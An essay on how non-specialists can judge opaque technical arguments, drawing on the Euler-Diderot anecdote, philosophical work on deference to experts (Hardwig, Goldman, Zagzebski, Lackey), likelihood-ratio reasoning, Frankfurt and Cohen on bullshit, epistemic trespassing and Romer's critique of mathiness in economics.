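# Opaque technical writing, false claims and deference to experts

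## The problem of an argument you cannot follow

A technical text is opaque when its intended reader cannot tell whether what it says is true, or even whether it means anything. A critique of a drug trial may be opaque to a patient, or an engineer's testimony to a juror. Training in one field gives little protection in another. A physicist reading economics, for example, lacks the training to judge its claims directly. Philosophers treat the problem as part of epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, because the people an opaque text can mislead must also learn most of what they know from specialists. Psychologists study it through experiments on persuasion.

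### Euler and Diderot

A much-repeated anecdote illustrates the problem. In 1773 the French philosopher Denis Diderot, an atheist, visited the court of Catherine the Great in St Petersburg. His talk amused the younger courtiers but alarmed the older ones, so the court told him that a learned mathematician had an algebraic proof of the existence of God. The mathematician, Leonhard Euler, approached him and said gravely, "Sir, (a + b^n)/n = x, therefore God exists; reply!" The formula only sets a number x equal to a combination of other numbers and has nothing to do with God. In the story, Diderot knew no algebra and could not answer. The court laughed, and he asked leave to return to France.

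The Euler-Diderot incident very likely never happened. The only source is an 1804 memoir by Dieudonné Thiébault, a French man of letters who had lived in Berlin. *The So-Called Euler-Diderot Incident* (Gillings, 1954) translates the passage and compares it with later retellings. Thiébault does not name the mathematician. In his account, Diderot sees that the proof is stupid and is willing to say so, but he realises that the court is mocking him and keeps quiet out of embarrassment. Thiébault adds that he does not vouch for the story and says only that people in the north believed it at the time.

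The familiar version of the story comes from *A Budget of Paradoxes* (1872) by the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan. He added Euler's name, the peals of laughter and the remark that algebra was "Hebrew" to Diderot. He also miscopied the formula's denominator, which is z in Thiébault. Later historians of mathematics copied De Morgan, and one of them, E. T. Bell, changed the line so that all mathematics was "Chinese" to Diderot.

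Diderot had in fact published five mathematical memoirs in 1748, as Krakeur and Krueger's *The Mathematical Writings of Diderot* pointed out. He used algebra and calculus with ease, and in an essay on probability he correctly solved a coin-tossing problem that the mathematician d'Alembert had got wrong. His one recorded remark about Euler calls him "good and respectable", and by the time he left Russia he had been ill and homesick for months. Some of the debunking was also mistaken. The historian Dirk Struik, whose verdict *The Euler-Diderot Encounter* reproduces, thought De Morgan had probably made the story up, but Thiébault's page rules that out. The historians who repeated the story were much like Diderot in it, because they knew mathematics but had not studied Diderot, and they took the story from someone who seemed to know.

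### The dilemma

True or not, the story describes a position that many readers will recognise. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discusses it in *Getting Eulered*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He imagines holding a belief that ordinary arguments seem to support, then meeting someone who produces complicated mathematics and says that it refutes the belief. He asks what he should do, short of studying for ten years.

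Alexander could dismiss the mathematics as sophistry, but a reader who always does this will never correct the errors that only mathematical treatment reveals. His example is health insurance. He thinks it can be right to refuse coverage for a very expensive treatment with a very small chance of working, but he found this hard to explain clearly without some arithmetic. Readers who distrust arithmetic will suspect a trick and keep their existing beliefs. He worries that he does the same with mathematics that is too hard for him. The alternative is to give in whenever he can't follow the mathematics, which means "letting anyone with a BA in Mathematics push you around."

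Sound and unsound technical objections can look much alike to a reader. R. A. Fisher, one of the main founders of modern statistics, attacked the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer with sophisticated arguments about how hard it is to prove causation. Causation is hard to prove, but Fisher was wrong about smoking, and he was also a paid consultant to the tobacco industry. Alexander compares this with a thirty-page critique of IQ research by the philosopher Clark Glymour. Alexander doubted he could keep some of its paragraphs in his head for more than thirty seconds, and he could not tell whether Glymour was making an important point or Eulering him with technical language he couldn't follow.

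De Morgan noticed the same difficulty. His *Budget* is mostly a catalogue of what Rice (2024), in *De Morgan's A Budget of Paradoxes*, calls mathematical cranks, frauds and pseudoscientists, and it opens with a fly trying to persuade a man that it is bigger than an elephant. If the man had never seen another fly or elephant, the fly could appeal to the effects of distance and the laws of sight, and someone who didn't know those subjects might be unable to reject the argument altogether. De Morgan's solution was to imagine a thousand flies, each claiming to be bigger than the elephant for different, often contradictory reasons, and each rejecting the others' reasons. A reader with a single technical paper has no competing arguments to compare it with.

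### Why nobody can check everything

Checking things personally cannot work as a general response to the dilemma, as the philosopher John Hardwig explained in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He believed, without having the evidence, that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalled because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat was of a particular type. He could imagine what it would take to get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but he could not imagine getting it for all of them. Some evidence might stay out of his reach however long he worked, since he had struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus and the case for relativity uses much harder mathematics.

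Specialists have the same problem. Hardwig's example is a physics paper of three and a half pages with 99 authors, reporting how often a beam of photons produced "charmed" particles in a detector at Stanford. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. Five groups then divided up the analysis, going through millions of pictures to find 47 events of the right kind. One group spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

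Hardwig concludes that the rational course is often to defer, which means believing a claim because a specialist does, without having judged the specialist's reasons. Someone who always insisted on judging the reasons themselves would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Hardwig allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is lying or has a stake in the answer, and may have to suspend judgement when the best experts disagree. Asking other doctors about a cardiologist is sensible, but it spreads the reliance over more doctors without removing it.

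All this assumes that the reader has found a real expert. Hardwig admits that an outsider's questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. He sets aside the "often excruciating practical problem" of picking out the best experts as a later step in the argument, but a non-specialist has to face it before deferring to anyone.

The problem is very old. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates and Critias discuss whether there could be a knowledge of knowledge itself, which would let its owner tell who knows something and who does not. Socrates tests the idea on medicine. To find out whether a man really is a doctor, you would have to judge whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether his treatment is right. That requires knowing medicine, so only another doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender. A general skill at recognising knowledge is no use here without knowledge of medicine.

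### Esoteric and exoteric statements

Plato's argument implies that a non-specialist can never have good grounds for trusting one claimed expert over another. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) weakens this argument by distinguishing esoteric statements from exoteric ones. An esoteric statement belongs to a field of expertise, and a non-specialist cannot judge whether it is true. An exoteric statement is one that a non-specialist can judge, either at once or later.

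The "later" matters because a statement can stop being esoteric. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. The prediction is esoteric for ordinary people in 2000, who could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can look up and check. Similarly, the claim that a particular repair will get an air conditioner running again is esoteric until somebody makes the repair and the owner can feel the cold air.

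The argument in *Charmides* fails because a patient can often see whether a treatment worked, even without the medical knowledge needed to judge the reasoning behind it. One recovery is weak evidence, since people also recover on their own, so Goldman asks whether the treated case recovers faster than untreated ones. A long run of successes is stronger evidence, because a doctor choosing among tens of thousands of medicines will not keep finding the right one by luck. But laypeople must often judge a claim before they can check it. A juror, for example, has to decide between two expert witnesses before the trial ends and cannot research their past records.

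Goldman also distinguishes two ways a statement can be esoteric. Non-specialists do not understand a *semantically* esoteric statement, usually because of its technical vocabulary. Hardwig gives an example, though he does not use the term. He could learn from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle while having no idea what a quark is. Readers understand an *epistemically* esoteric statement but cannot check it. The eclipse prediction is an example, since everybody knows what it means.

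A good explanation can make a claim understandable without giving the reader a way to judge whether it is true. If someone rewrote Glymour's thirty pages in everyday words, a reader might know exactly what he was claiming about IQ and still be unable to tell whether he was right. So a text can be opaque in the sense defined at the start even when every sentence is easy to read. Plain style helps by making it easier to find the statements that need checking.

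### Direct and indirect justification

A reader can be justified in believing an expert's conclusion either directly or indirectly. Suppose your car stalls, as in Hardwig's example, and a mechanic says the carburettor needs rebuilding. If she shows you a blocked fuel passage, and you know that an engine starved of fuel will stall, your justification is direct, because you have grounds for accepting her premises and can see that they support her conclusion. If the parts mean nothing to you, but she has fixed your last three cars after other garages had failed, your justification is indirect. You have a reason to believe that she has good reasons, but you do not have those reasons yourself.

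Goldman's account of indirect justification starts with debates. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and never receives a rebuttal in return, a listener who cannot judge the rebuttals may still infer that the first expert probably knows more. Goldman calls this inference delicate, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

Hardwig and Goldman disagree about whether such reasons are evidence. Hardwig accepts that they can make a belief rational, but denies that they are evidence for the claim itself. He would say that the argument for rebuilding the carburettor is no stronger once you learn that the mechanic has made it, and that a chain of people trusting one another has to end with somebody who has looked inside. This is right about the argument but seems less right about your position, because a reliable mechanic's opinion ought to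 change how likely you think it is that the carburettor is at fault. Goldman treats an expert's belief as evidence to weigh like any other, which is more useful for a reader who has to decide how much to believe.

### The likelihood ratio

The weighing uses a quantity called the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

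A ratio of 1 means the evidence is no help in judging the claim, because it would turn up just as often if the claim were false as if it were true. If the ratio is above 1, the evidence supports the claim, and if it is below 1, the evidence counts against it.

Medical tests give the clearest examples. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, considers breast cancer screening in a region where 1% of women have the disease. The test is positive for 90% of women with cancer and 9% of women without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/9, or 10. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, while about 89 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. Only 9 of the 98 positive results, roughly one in ten, come from women with cancer, even though a likelihood ratio of 10 sounds like strong evidence. When Gigerenzer asked 160 gynaecologists how likely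 a woman with a positive result was to have cancer, 60% of them put the chance between 80% and 90%.

The general rule, which Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, state for doctors, uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In the screening example, the odds of cancer before the test are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 10 gives 10 to 99, which is again a probability of a little over 9%. Altman and Bland's example is a liver scan, a much weaker test with a ratio of only 2.41. Three quarters of the patients in that study had diseased livers, so a positive scan raised the odds of disease from 3 to 1 to about 7.2 to 1, and 88% of the patients with a positive scan were ill. If only a quarter of patients had the disease, 45% of those with a positive scan would be ill.

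So a reader needs to know how likely the claim was beforehand and how much the evidence should change that estimate. Technical arguments seldom come with percentages, but a rough comparison is still possible. If false papers in some field contained equations as often as true ones, the presence of equations would have a ratio of 1, however impressive they looked.

### Where to start

It makes sense to start with the text, which is the easiest thing to examine. A layperson can judge some of its statements directly, and can sometimes get round the rest, as Slate Star Codex suggests, by asking whether the conclusion would follow even if the mathematics were correct. The next thing to examine is the source, meaning the author and the field. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about it, ranging from the experts' arguments to their track records. Outside checks usually take longer, because they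 need a second specialist, a team to repeat the experiment, or someone to write a machine-checked proof, in which a small program can verify every step. The decision comes last, but a patient deciding whether to take a drug or a juror who has to vote must often make it before the checks are finished.

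## How justified deference differs from exploited authority

A patient or juror who must decide before anyone has finished checking a claim has to trust somebody. Deference is justified when that trust rests on something that would probably be absent if the claim were false, such as a long record of correct predictions or the agreement of a rival who had a motive to object. In exploited authority, the trust rests on something that would be present even if the claim were false.

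Suppose an article full of equations argues that a common food additive damages the kidneys. You can't follow the equations, but you believe the article because it sounds authoritative. Then you learn that a toxicologist who has defended the additive for years has gone through the article and now agrees with it. The author could have included the equations whether or not the additive was harmful, but the toxicologist would probably have found something to object to if the additive were safe.

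### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100 technical claims, 30 are true, and each comes with an argument. Readers find the argument compelling for 90% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, because a skilled writer can make most things sound right. That makes 27 compelling arguments for true claims and 56 for false ones. Finding an argument compelling should therefore raise a reader's estimate of the chance that its claim is true only from 30% to about 33% (27 in 83).

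Suppose a reviewer assesses 30 true claims and 70 false ones, and endorses 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. The reviewer will endorse 27 true claims and 7 false ones, so an endorsed claim has about a 79% chance of being true.

True claims are as likely to get a compelling argument as an endorsement, but false claims get compelling arguments much more often. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.125 for the compelling argument and 9 for the endorsement. It would take about nineteen independent compelling arguments to move a reader as far as one endorsement. A reader who treats the feeling of being convinced as if it were the endorsement will be 79% sure of a claim that deserves 33% confidence.

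Justified deference can still lead to a false belief, as it does for 7 of the 34 endorsed claims, and exploited authority can lead to a true one. An endorsement also stops being evidence if somebody pays the reviewer to endorse 90% of all claims, true or false. The ratio then drops to 1, and readers should leave the probability that a claim is true at 30%. Those who don't know about the payment will still raise it to 79%. They are being reasonable, but someone has exploited their trust.

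### A right to believe what you are told

Some philosophers think a hearer needs no prior evidence about a speaker to be justified in believing them. Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle, which Goldman quotes and tests, entitles a person to accept whatever someone presents as true, provided that it is "intelligible to him" and that he has no stronger reason to doubt it. Burge does not base this entitlement on experience that speakers are usually right. Richard Foley similarly thinks it reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us when we know nothing special about their reliability. Goldman suspects that a fear of scepticism motivates both views. Nobody has personally checked enough of what other people say to establish that it is usually true, so without some default right to believe it, we might have to give up most of what we know.

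Burge's principle covers only what is "intelligible" to you, so it gives you no right to accept a technical passage you cannot understand. But many opaque texts end in a conclusion that anybody can understand, such as that an additive damages the kidneys. The principle gives you a right to accept that conclusion, even if you understood nothing in the thirty pages before it, unless you have stronger reasons not to.

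Goldman gives two examples of how quickly such reasons can arise. In the first, a passer-by states a sophisticated mathematical proposition that you understand but have never considered. Whether you should accept it surely depends on whether the speaker is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old child. In the second, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. You may well be entitled to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Burge could accept both verdicts, since the principle allows for exceptions. But a default right to believe each expert doesn't help when two experts contradict each other.

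Goldman also wonders whether trust in speech might rest on experience after all. A small child who hears an adult talk about the cat can see that the adult is looking at it. After enough cases like this, the child has some evidence that people talk about things they are in a position to know. A non-specialist reading a technical paper cannot check in this way whether the author is in a position to know.

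*Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* argues that the default right to believe what we are told lapses in what Guerrero calls strategic expertise contexts. In these, one side knows far more than the other, both sides know this, and the expert's interests differ enough from the listener's to give some reason for doubt. A surgeon may want a patient to accept that a bad outcome was bad luck, for example, or a scientist may want a grant. The listener then has to look into the expert's incentives and reliability before believing. Defenders of the default right usually think of cases like a stranger giving directions, who has no reason to mislead you, but Guerrero thinks such cases are less typical than philosophers assume. He compares testimony to perception in a world where many of the houses are fun houses full of distorting mirrors. He admits that nobody has measured how much testimony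 is like this, but technical arguments used to sell something clearly are.

### Letting an expert's judgement replace your own

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives experts much more power over the people who trust them. Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, sets out two of her conditions. The first is preemption, which means that an authority's belief in a claim p gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". The second is content-independence, which means that if the authority had believed something else, I would have had reason to believe that instead. Someone counts as an authority for me if I judge, as conscientiously as I can, that believing them will serve me better than working the matter out myself.

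A person who defers still has the replaced reasons. Zagzebski compares this person to a driver at a red light, who may be in a hurry and may also fear a fine. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops because the light is red, without weighing either of those reasons.

The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Lackey calls it the Track Record Argument in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose an expert gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right and you get 60, and your mistakes are independent of the expert's. You will disagree on about 42 questions, and the expert will be right on 36 of those. If you always follow the expert, you score 90. If you lean towards the expert but still go with your own answer in half of the disagreements, without knowing where you are more likely to be right, you score about 75.

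Zagzebski also cites experiments on prediction. A light flashes green 75% of the time, and the subject has to guess the next colour. Rats pick green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about three quarters of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time. She concludes that once we have identified an expert, we should always follow the expert's advice.

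Lackey objects that this leaves people with no defence against a bad authority. Someone raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that her community is a better guide than her own thinking, because the community supplied the beliefs she judges with. The more closed the group, the more easily its teachings will survive her reflection. Lackey also imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as a moral authority. The pastor tells her that women are morally inferior to men. She has a great deal of evidence against this, but preemption stops her from using it.

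Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can show that someone is not an authority. If your doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you would trust your belief that this is too many over your belief in the doctor. Lackey replies that a claim seems outrageous only when you weigh it against other things you know, and preemption rules out that weighing. She adds that a person who has relied on one authority for years has had no reason to collect other evidence, and so has little to fall back on if the authority turns out to be a fraud.

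Raz's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't establish preemption. You would also score 90 if you weighed the expert's word against everything else you know and found that it outweighed the rest every time. You might score higher if you did as Lackey suggests and followed the expert except when you know, or are certain, that the expert is wrong, or when the claim is highly doubtful. In the example, you get six questions right that the expert gets wrong. If you could recognise two of them, you would score 92.

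Overruling an expert helps only if you are right more than half the time when you do it. Readers can feel certain that a technical paper contains a mistake because they have misunderstood it. Lackey's exceptions are safest when the reader's knowledge comes from outside the field. For example, a reader needs no medical knowledge to see that nobody can swallow 4,000 pills an hour.

Some defenders of preemption have moved in this direction. Thomas Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, discusses a trusted expert who says that it will rain millstones tomorrow. He argues that laypeople should not set their own reasons within the field against an expert's, and cannot reject a judgement just because it sounds outrageous. They can still use reasons from outside the field to decide whether the person deserves to be treated as an authority. Lackey has since argued, in *Preemption and the Problem of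 the Predatory Expert*, that experts who prey on those who trust them are a problem for both the original view and its later versions. Hexsel disagrees, and defends a narrower version that allows laypeople to dissent in limited cases.

### The expert as adviser

Lackey would treat every expert as an adviser whose word is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. Courts already treat expert witnesses this way. Nobody tells jurors that an expert has settled the question, and they would have little left to decide if one had.

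This model fits the arithmetic of likelihood ratios well. It needs no special rule for outrageous claims, because they start with a low probability. If you gave a claim one chance in a million, an endorsement with a ratio of 9 would raise it only to about one in 110,000. The model also works when experts disagree, whereas preemption does not, because two contradictory beliefs cannot both replace your own. Suppose you give a claim a 30% chance, and two equally reliable experts, judging independently, disagree about it. Their judgments cancel out, so you stay at 30%. If the expert in favour is more reliable, with a ratio of 9 against the other's 3, you end up at about 56%.

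Lackey argues that even a complete novice can have evidence of an expert's reliability, sometimes strong enough to justify accepting whatever the expert says. Lackey's example is someone who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue and has no framework for assessing the answer. Hardwig would call this person's trust blind. From the outside, the novice's deference looks like Zagzebski's preemption. The difference shows only when something goes wrong, because the novice has kept the evidence that could count against the scientist.

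Advisers must also be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's cases, an oncologist called Matilda is off work when a patient's test results arrive. A competent colleague reads them but has time to tell her only the diagnosis, pancreatic cancer. Matilda states this flatly to the patient. The diagnosis is correct, and Lackey allows that Matilda may know it, but she cannot explain what the scans showed or respond if the patient doubts them. Lackey thinks she should not have asserted it in that way.

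Lackey is less convincing on how to find a good adviser. She says that even if you can't tell which of two experts is more reliable, you can tell which one explains things clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. Those are good qualities in a doctor, and she does not claim that they make reliability unimportant. But a person selling useless supplements can have all of them, and may have more time for customers than an oncologist has for patients. A clear explanation is evidence of reliability only if people who explain things well are also right more often.

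### Speakers who don't care whether it is true

The supplement seller need not be lying. *On bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988) defines bullshit as speech by someone who is indifferent to whether it is true. One of its examples is a Fourth of July orator who talks about "our great and blessed country" and its divinely guided founders. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot. He isn't trying to deceive them about American history, and he would say the same things whatever that history was. A consultant who puts a statistical model into a report because clients expect one is doing something similar.

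A liar has to think he knows the truth in order to steer people away from it. Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to the truth and hides only this indifference, which is why Frankfurt considers bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying. For example, if you know that a shopkeeper always lies about whether a delivery has arrived, you can believe the opposite of what he says. But if he says whatever will get you to leave, you learn nothing about the delivery from his answer.

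Frankfurt thinks people are bound to talk this way whenever their obligations or opportunities to speak go beyond what they know. Experts are often in that position, for example when a journalist asks about something slightly outside their subject.

### Text that nobody can make clear

Readers can rarely tell whether an author cared about the truth, so the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, looks for the fault in the text instead. He calls academic writing "unclarifiable" if it is obscure and any clear version of it would no longer be recognisable as what the text said. A hard proof is clarifiable, because a good teacher can explain it without turning it into a different proof.

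Cohen offers a test that he credits to Arthur Brown. The reader adds "not" to a statement, or removes it, and checks whether the statement becomes more or less plausible. If its plausibility does not change, the reader has not grasped what the statement says. Cohen expects the physicist Alan Sokal's hoax article to fail this test. Sokal wrote it as deliberate nonsense about quantum gravity, and the journal *Social Text* published it as serious work in 1996.

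The test is useful, but non-specialists have to be careful with it. Most people would find "the Higgs field has a non-zero value in empty space" just as plausible with a "not" in it, yet physicists understand it perfectly well. If you fail the test, you haven't understood the sentence. Failure begins to suggest that there is nothing to understand only when people trained in the field also fail.

According to the magazine Prospect, Frankfurt made a different objection, that Cohen refuses to define "clear" and so cannot say what counts as unclarifiable. Frankfurt added that a text may seem absurd at first because it is original and complex. Cohen does decline to define the word, and he accepts that people with different standards of clarity will condemn different texts and that some of those people will be wrong.

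Cohen allows that an honest person can read bullshit, believe it and repeat it. His example is a sentence by the French philosopher Étienne Balibar about "the determinant intervention of class struggle in the very fabric of history". Cohen says that the sentence sounds good if you read it quickly, but that reading it slowly shows it to be a model of bullshit. He also says that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker.

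The philosopher Michael Otsuka, in a letter that Cohen quotes, explains how honest academics might come to write like this. They are trying to be profound, but when they write something clear, or clarify something unclear, they can see that it isn't profound. They can go on believing a passage is profound only if nobody can clarify it. They end up mistaking their own failure to understand for a sign of depth, as readers do in what Dan Sperber calls the guru effect.

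A sincere author isn't lying, but may be repeating something empty or may have been taken in by their own prose. Cohen advises critics to attack the text, which everyone can see, and not the author's motives.

### A true claim backed by a bluff

Frankfurt compares bullshit to counterfeit money. A forged note may be an exact copy of a real one, but it is still fake because of how somebody made it. Similarly, a bullshitter can fake an argument and still reach a true conclusion. Cohen uses the word differently, and would not call a true statement bullshit however little its speaker cared whether it was true.

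A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking might invent an equation to prove that smoking causes lung cancer. The patient can't follow the equation, but it impresses him and he believes the doctor. His belief is true, and giving up smoking will probably do him good. But the equation would have persuaded him just as well that carrots cause lung cancer, so it gives him no reason for his belief, and he is lucky that the doctor used it to support a true claim. If he also knows that the doctor has treated lung disease for twenty years, he has a good reason to believe the claim, and he should keep that reason when he finds out that the equation was invented.

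If a bluff was the only thing that raised a reader's confidence in a claim, discovering it should return that confidence to where it started. Sometimes confidence should fall further, because a person with a good argument would usually have given it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that authors bluff when arguing for 10% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Discovering a bluff then has a likelihood ratio of one quarter, and the probability of a claim that began at 30% drops to about 10%. The claim may still be true, so a reader would be wrong to treat an exposed bluff as proof that it is false.

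### Experts outside their own field

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later announced that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. Vitamin manufacturers helped pay for his promotion of vitamin C and made fortunes. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as his first example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence.

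Pauling's expertise in chemistry was real, which makes misplaced trust in him harder to detect than trust in a quack. Suppose he would have endorsed 90% of true claims in both chemistry and medicine, but 10% of false claims in chemistry and 70% in medicine. If a claim had a 30% chance of being true before he endorsed it, his endorsement would raise that chance to 79% in chemistry but only to about 36% in medicine. People who trusted him on vitamin C as much as they would have on chemistry were relying on his track record in a different subject.

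Ballantyne defines expertise in a field as having enough of its evidence to answer its questions reliably, together with the skills to interpret that evidence. The boundaries of expertise are often hard to see because many questions need several fields. Working out what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. R. A. Fisher's attack on the evidence about smoking seems to be another case. He was a great authority on statistical inference, but the question also depended on medicine.

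Experts who learn that they have strayed in this way can defend themselves, Ballantyne says, but the defences rarely work. They might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. That is fair about astrology, but showing that a field is worthless usually takes a good deal of knowledge. Or they might say that evidence from their own field settles the question, but then they need to explain why others still disagree about it.

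Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that the expert's skills carry over. Psychologists have studied this kind of transfer for more than a century, and it happens when the new task is close to the old one. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys in Cincinnati shot at an underwater target with a BB gun. Some first learned how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the depth of the target, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others.

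People often fail to transfer skills to very different problems. In one study, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine could not solve a puzzle about warfare with the same structure. People can also apply skills where they don't belong. Researchers told schoolchildren that a ship had 26 sheep and 10 goats on board and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number. One boy who answered 36 explained that adding was the kind of thing you did in problems like this.

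None of these experiments tested a Nobel laureate. Ballantyne argues that experts in a new field have no track record there to show that their skills transfer, though he doesn't claim that transfer is impossible. He compares them to a classical pianist who claims to be able to play jazz without having studied it. The pianist might be right, but people will want to hear him play. The experts' own confidence is a poor substitute for a track record, because someone who lacks the knowledge to answer a question well often lacks the knowledge to notice a bad answer.

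Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, criticises the idea of trespassing. He takes Ballantyne to be telling people to stay in their lane, and asks who decides where the lanes are. *Friend or Foe?* (2023) also argues for a more charitable attitude to trespassers. Smith's question is a good one, because if each field set its own boundaries, astrologers could decide who may criticise astrology. But Ballantyne accepts that outsiders may investigate a field, and objects to their holding confident opinions about it. He suspects that most important questions require some trespassing, and recommends doing it with someone from the other field who can test the answer. He also notes that experts can stay within their own subject by speaking conditionally. A statistician can say that a conclusion follows if the medical records are accurate, and leave doctors to judge the records.

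Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, also warns that expert opinions often include judgements from outside the expert's domain, particularly about values. When a kidney specialist tells an 85-year-old man that dialysis isn't worth it, the specialist is judging partly how long he would live with and without the treatment, and partly whether the extra months would be worth living on dialysis. The patient has no reason to defer on the second judgement.

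## How a technical text gets a false claim past its readers

A patient can often spot a value judgement in a doctor's opinion because it is in plain words. Weak points in technical writing are harder to see, but many follow a few common patterns that a non-specialist can learn to recognise. An author may use any of these patterns on purpose or by accident.

### A label in place of a cause

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a learned name for the power to put people to sleep. His explanation is circular, meaning it only restates what it was supposed to explain.

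A technical label can sound like a discovery when it only renames the effect it is supposed to explain. Suppose a consultant reports that a hospital ward makes many medication errors because of its "low safety maturity". If she measured safety maturity by counting errors, her claim is only that the ward makes errors because it makes errors. The label may refer to a real cause if she measured it with a staff survey instead, and wards with low scores went on to make more errors the next year. To tell these cases apart, a reader can ask whether anyone could apply the label without first seeing the effect.

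*Words and sorcery* (Oxenham and Sutton, 2015), an article on bad writing in psychology, quotes the social psychologist Michael Billig, who complains that academics use impressive concepts "to cover over a lack of discovery". It also quotes the psychologist Roy Baumeister, who defends jargon by pointing out that everyday words are fuzzy and that a carefully defined term lets informed readers know exactly what the writer means.

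A label that explains nothing can still be useful if its author admits this. Robert Solow's 1956 model of economic growth links a country's output to its capital and labour, and a large remainder, called A, covers everything else. Noahpinion's *Paul Romer on Mathiness* (2015) points out that nobody can measure the stock of ideas in A except as what is left over. It is honest to call A "the part we can't explain", but an economist who says that a country grew because A rose has said only that something other than capital and labour made it grow.

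### A correct formula about something else

The formula in the Euler story had nothing to do with God, but in real cases the formula is usually closely related to the conclusion, which makes the false claim harder to catch. Suppose a company promises to pay you £1,000 a month for ever, after a waiting period. It tells you, correctly, that the length of the wait doesn't affect your long-run monthly income, but if the wait is a thousand years, you will die before the first payment.

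The economist Paul Romer found a mistake like this in a 2014 paper by Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll. Their model economy grew steadily at about 2% a year, but only under an assumption about knowledge that was hard to justify. So they offered an alternative in which people start with limited knowledge and new knowledge arrives very rarely, at a rate β. They called the two versions "observationally equivalent", meaning that no observation could tell them apart.

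Romer's appendix on the mathematics shows that the answer depends on which limit you take first:

- for any fixed β above zero, growth approaches 2% as time goes on for ever;
- at any fixed date, growth approaches zero as β gets smaller.

Lucas and Moll relied on the long-run result, which is correct. But people can only observe an economy at a particular date. In Romer's plots, growth at year 300 is close to 2% in some of the alternative economies and close to zero in those where new knowledge arrives more rarely. Romer says that Lucas and Moll left the claim in the published paper after he and others told them about the problem.

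The sign to look for is a formula that measures something other than what the conclusion is about. A non-specialist could not have derived either limit but could have asked when the growth rate reaches 2%.

### A word that changes its meaning

*Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (Romer, 2015) calls this kind of writing "mathiness". Mathiness mixes words and symbols as real mathematical theory does, but "leaves ample room for slippage" between the two, and between theoretical claims and claims about the world. In Solow's model, by contrast, the word "capital" stands for a particular variable, for figures in the national accounts, and for machines and buildings that anyone can look at.

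One of Romer's cases is a 2010 paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, which adds a new input to production called "location". Most readers think they know what a location is. Economists also have precise theories of location, but Romer says the equations in this paper are completely different from theirs. The input has no unit of measurement, and nobody could observe it. McGrattan and Prescott state without explanation that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether one more 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as one more five-year-old.

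Noahpinion doubts that "location" is much worse than "human capital", which Romer gives as a good example. Human capital is also hard to measure, because nobody can buy or sell it separately from the person who has it. Romer answered that every map leaves things out, but a simple map is still better than "incoherent scribbling". He has a point, because a term can be defined even if it is hard to measure. Economists can at least say that a year of training should add to a worker's human capital, but it is unclear what would add to location apart from more people.

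The most direct reply to Romer came from David Andolfatto, an economist who had built a growth model of the kind Romer's paper attacks, though the paper doesn't name him. Romer had objected to the claim, in a 2009 paper by Lucas, that putting knowledge into books and machines "does not by itself provide an engine of sustained growth". He called it false because growth does continue in models where the variety or quality of machines keeps rising.

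Andolfatto (2015) asked whether Romer would have been happier with "does not necessarily provide". He thought the quarrel was about English and had little to do with mathematics, and that Romer should have tested the logic of Lucas's model and its fit to the data. Romer answered in *Why the Mathiness in Lucas (2009) Matters* that the sentence was there to hide a problem in Lucas's model.

The sentence can mean that machines never sustain growth or that they don't always do so. Only "never" would be a reason to leave machines out of a theory of growth, and it is false. A reader might accept the sentence because "not always" is true, then later remember it as "never". Lucas may not have needed the stronger claim, though. Andolfatto points out that Lucas called the existing theories interesting and said only that they were not central.

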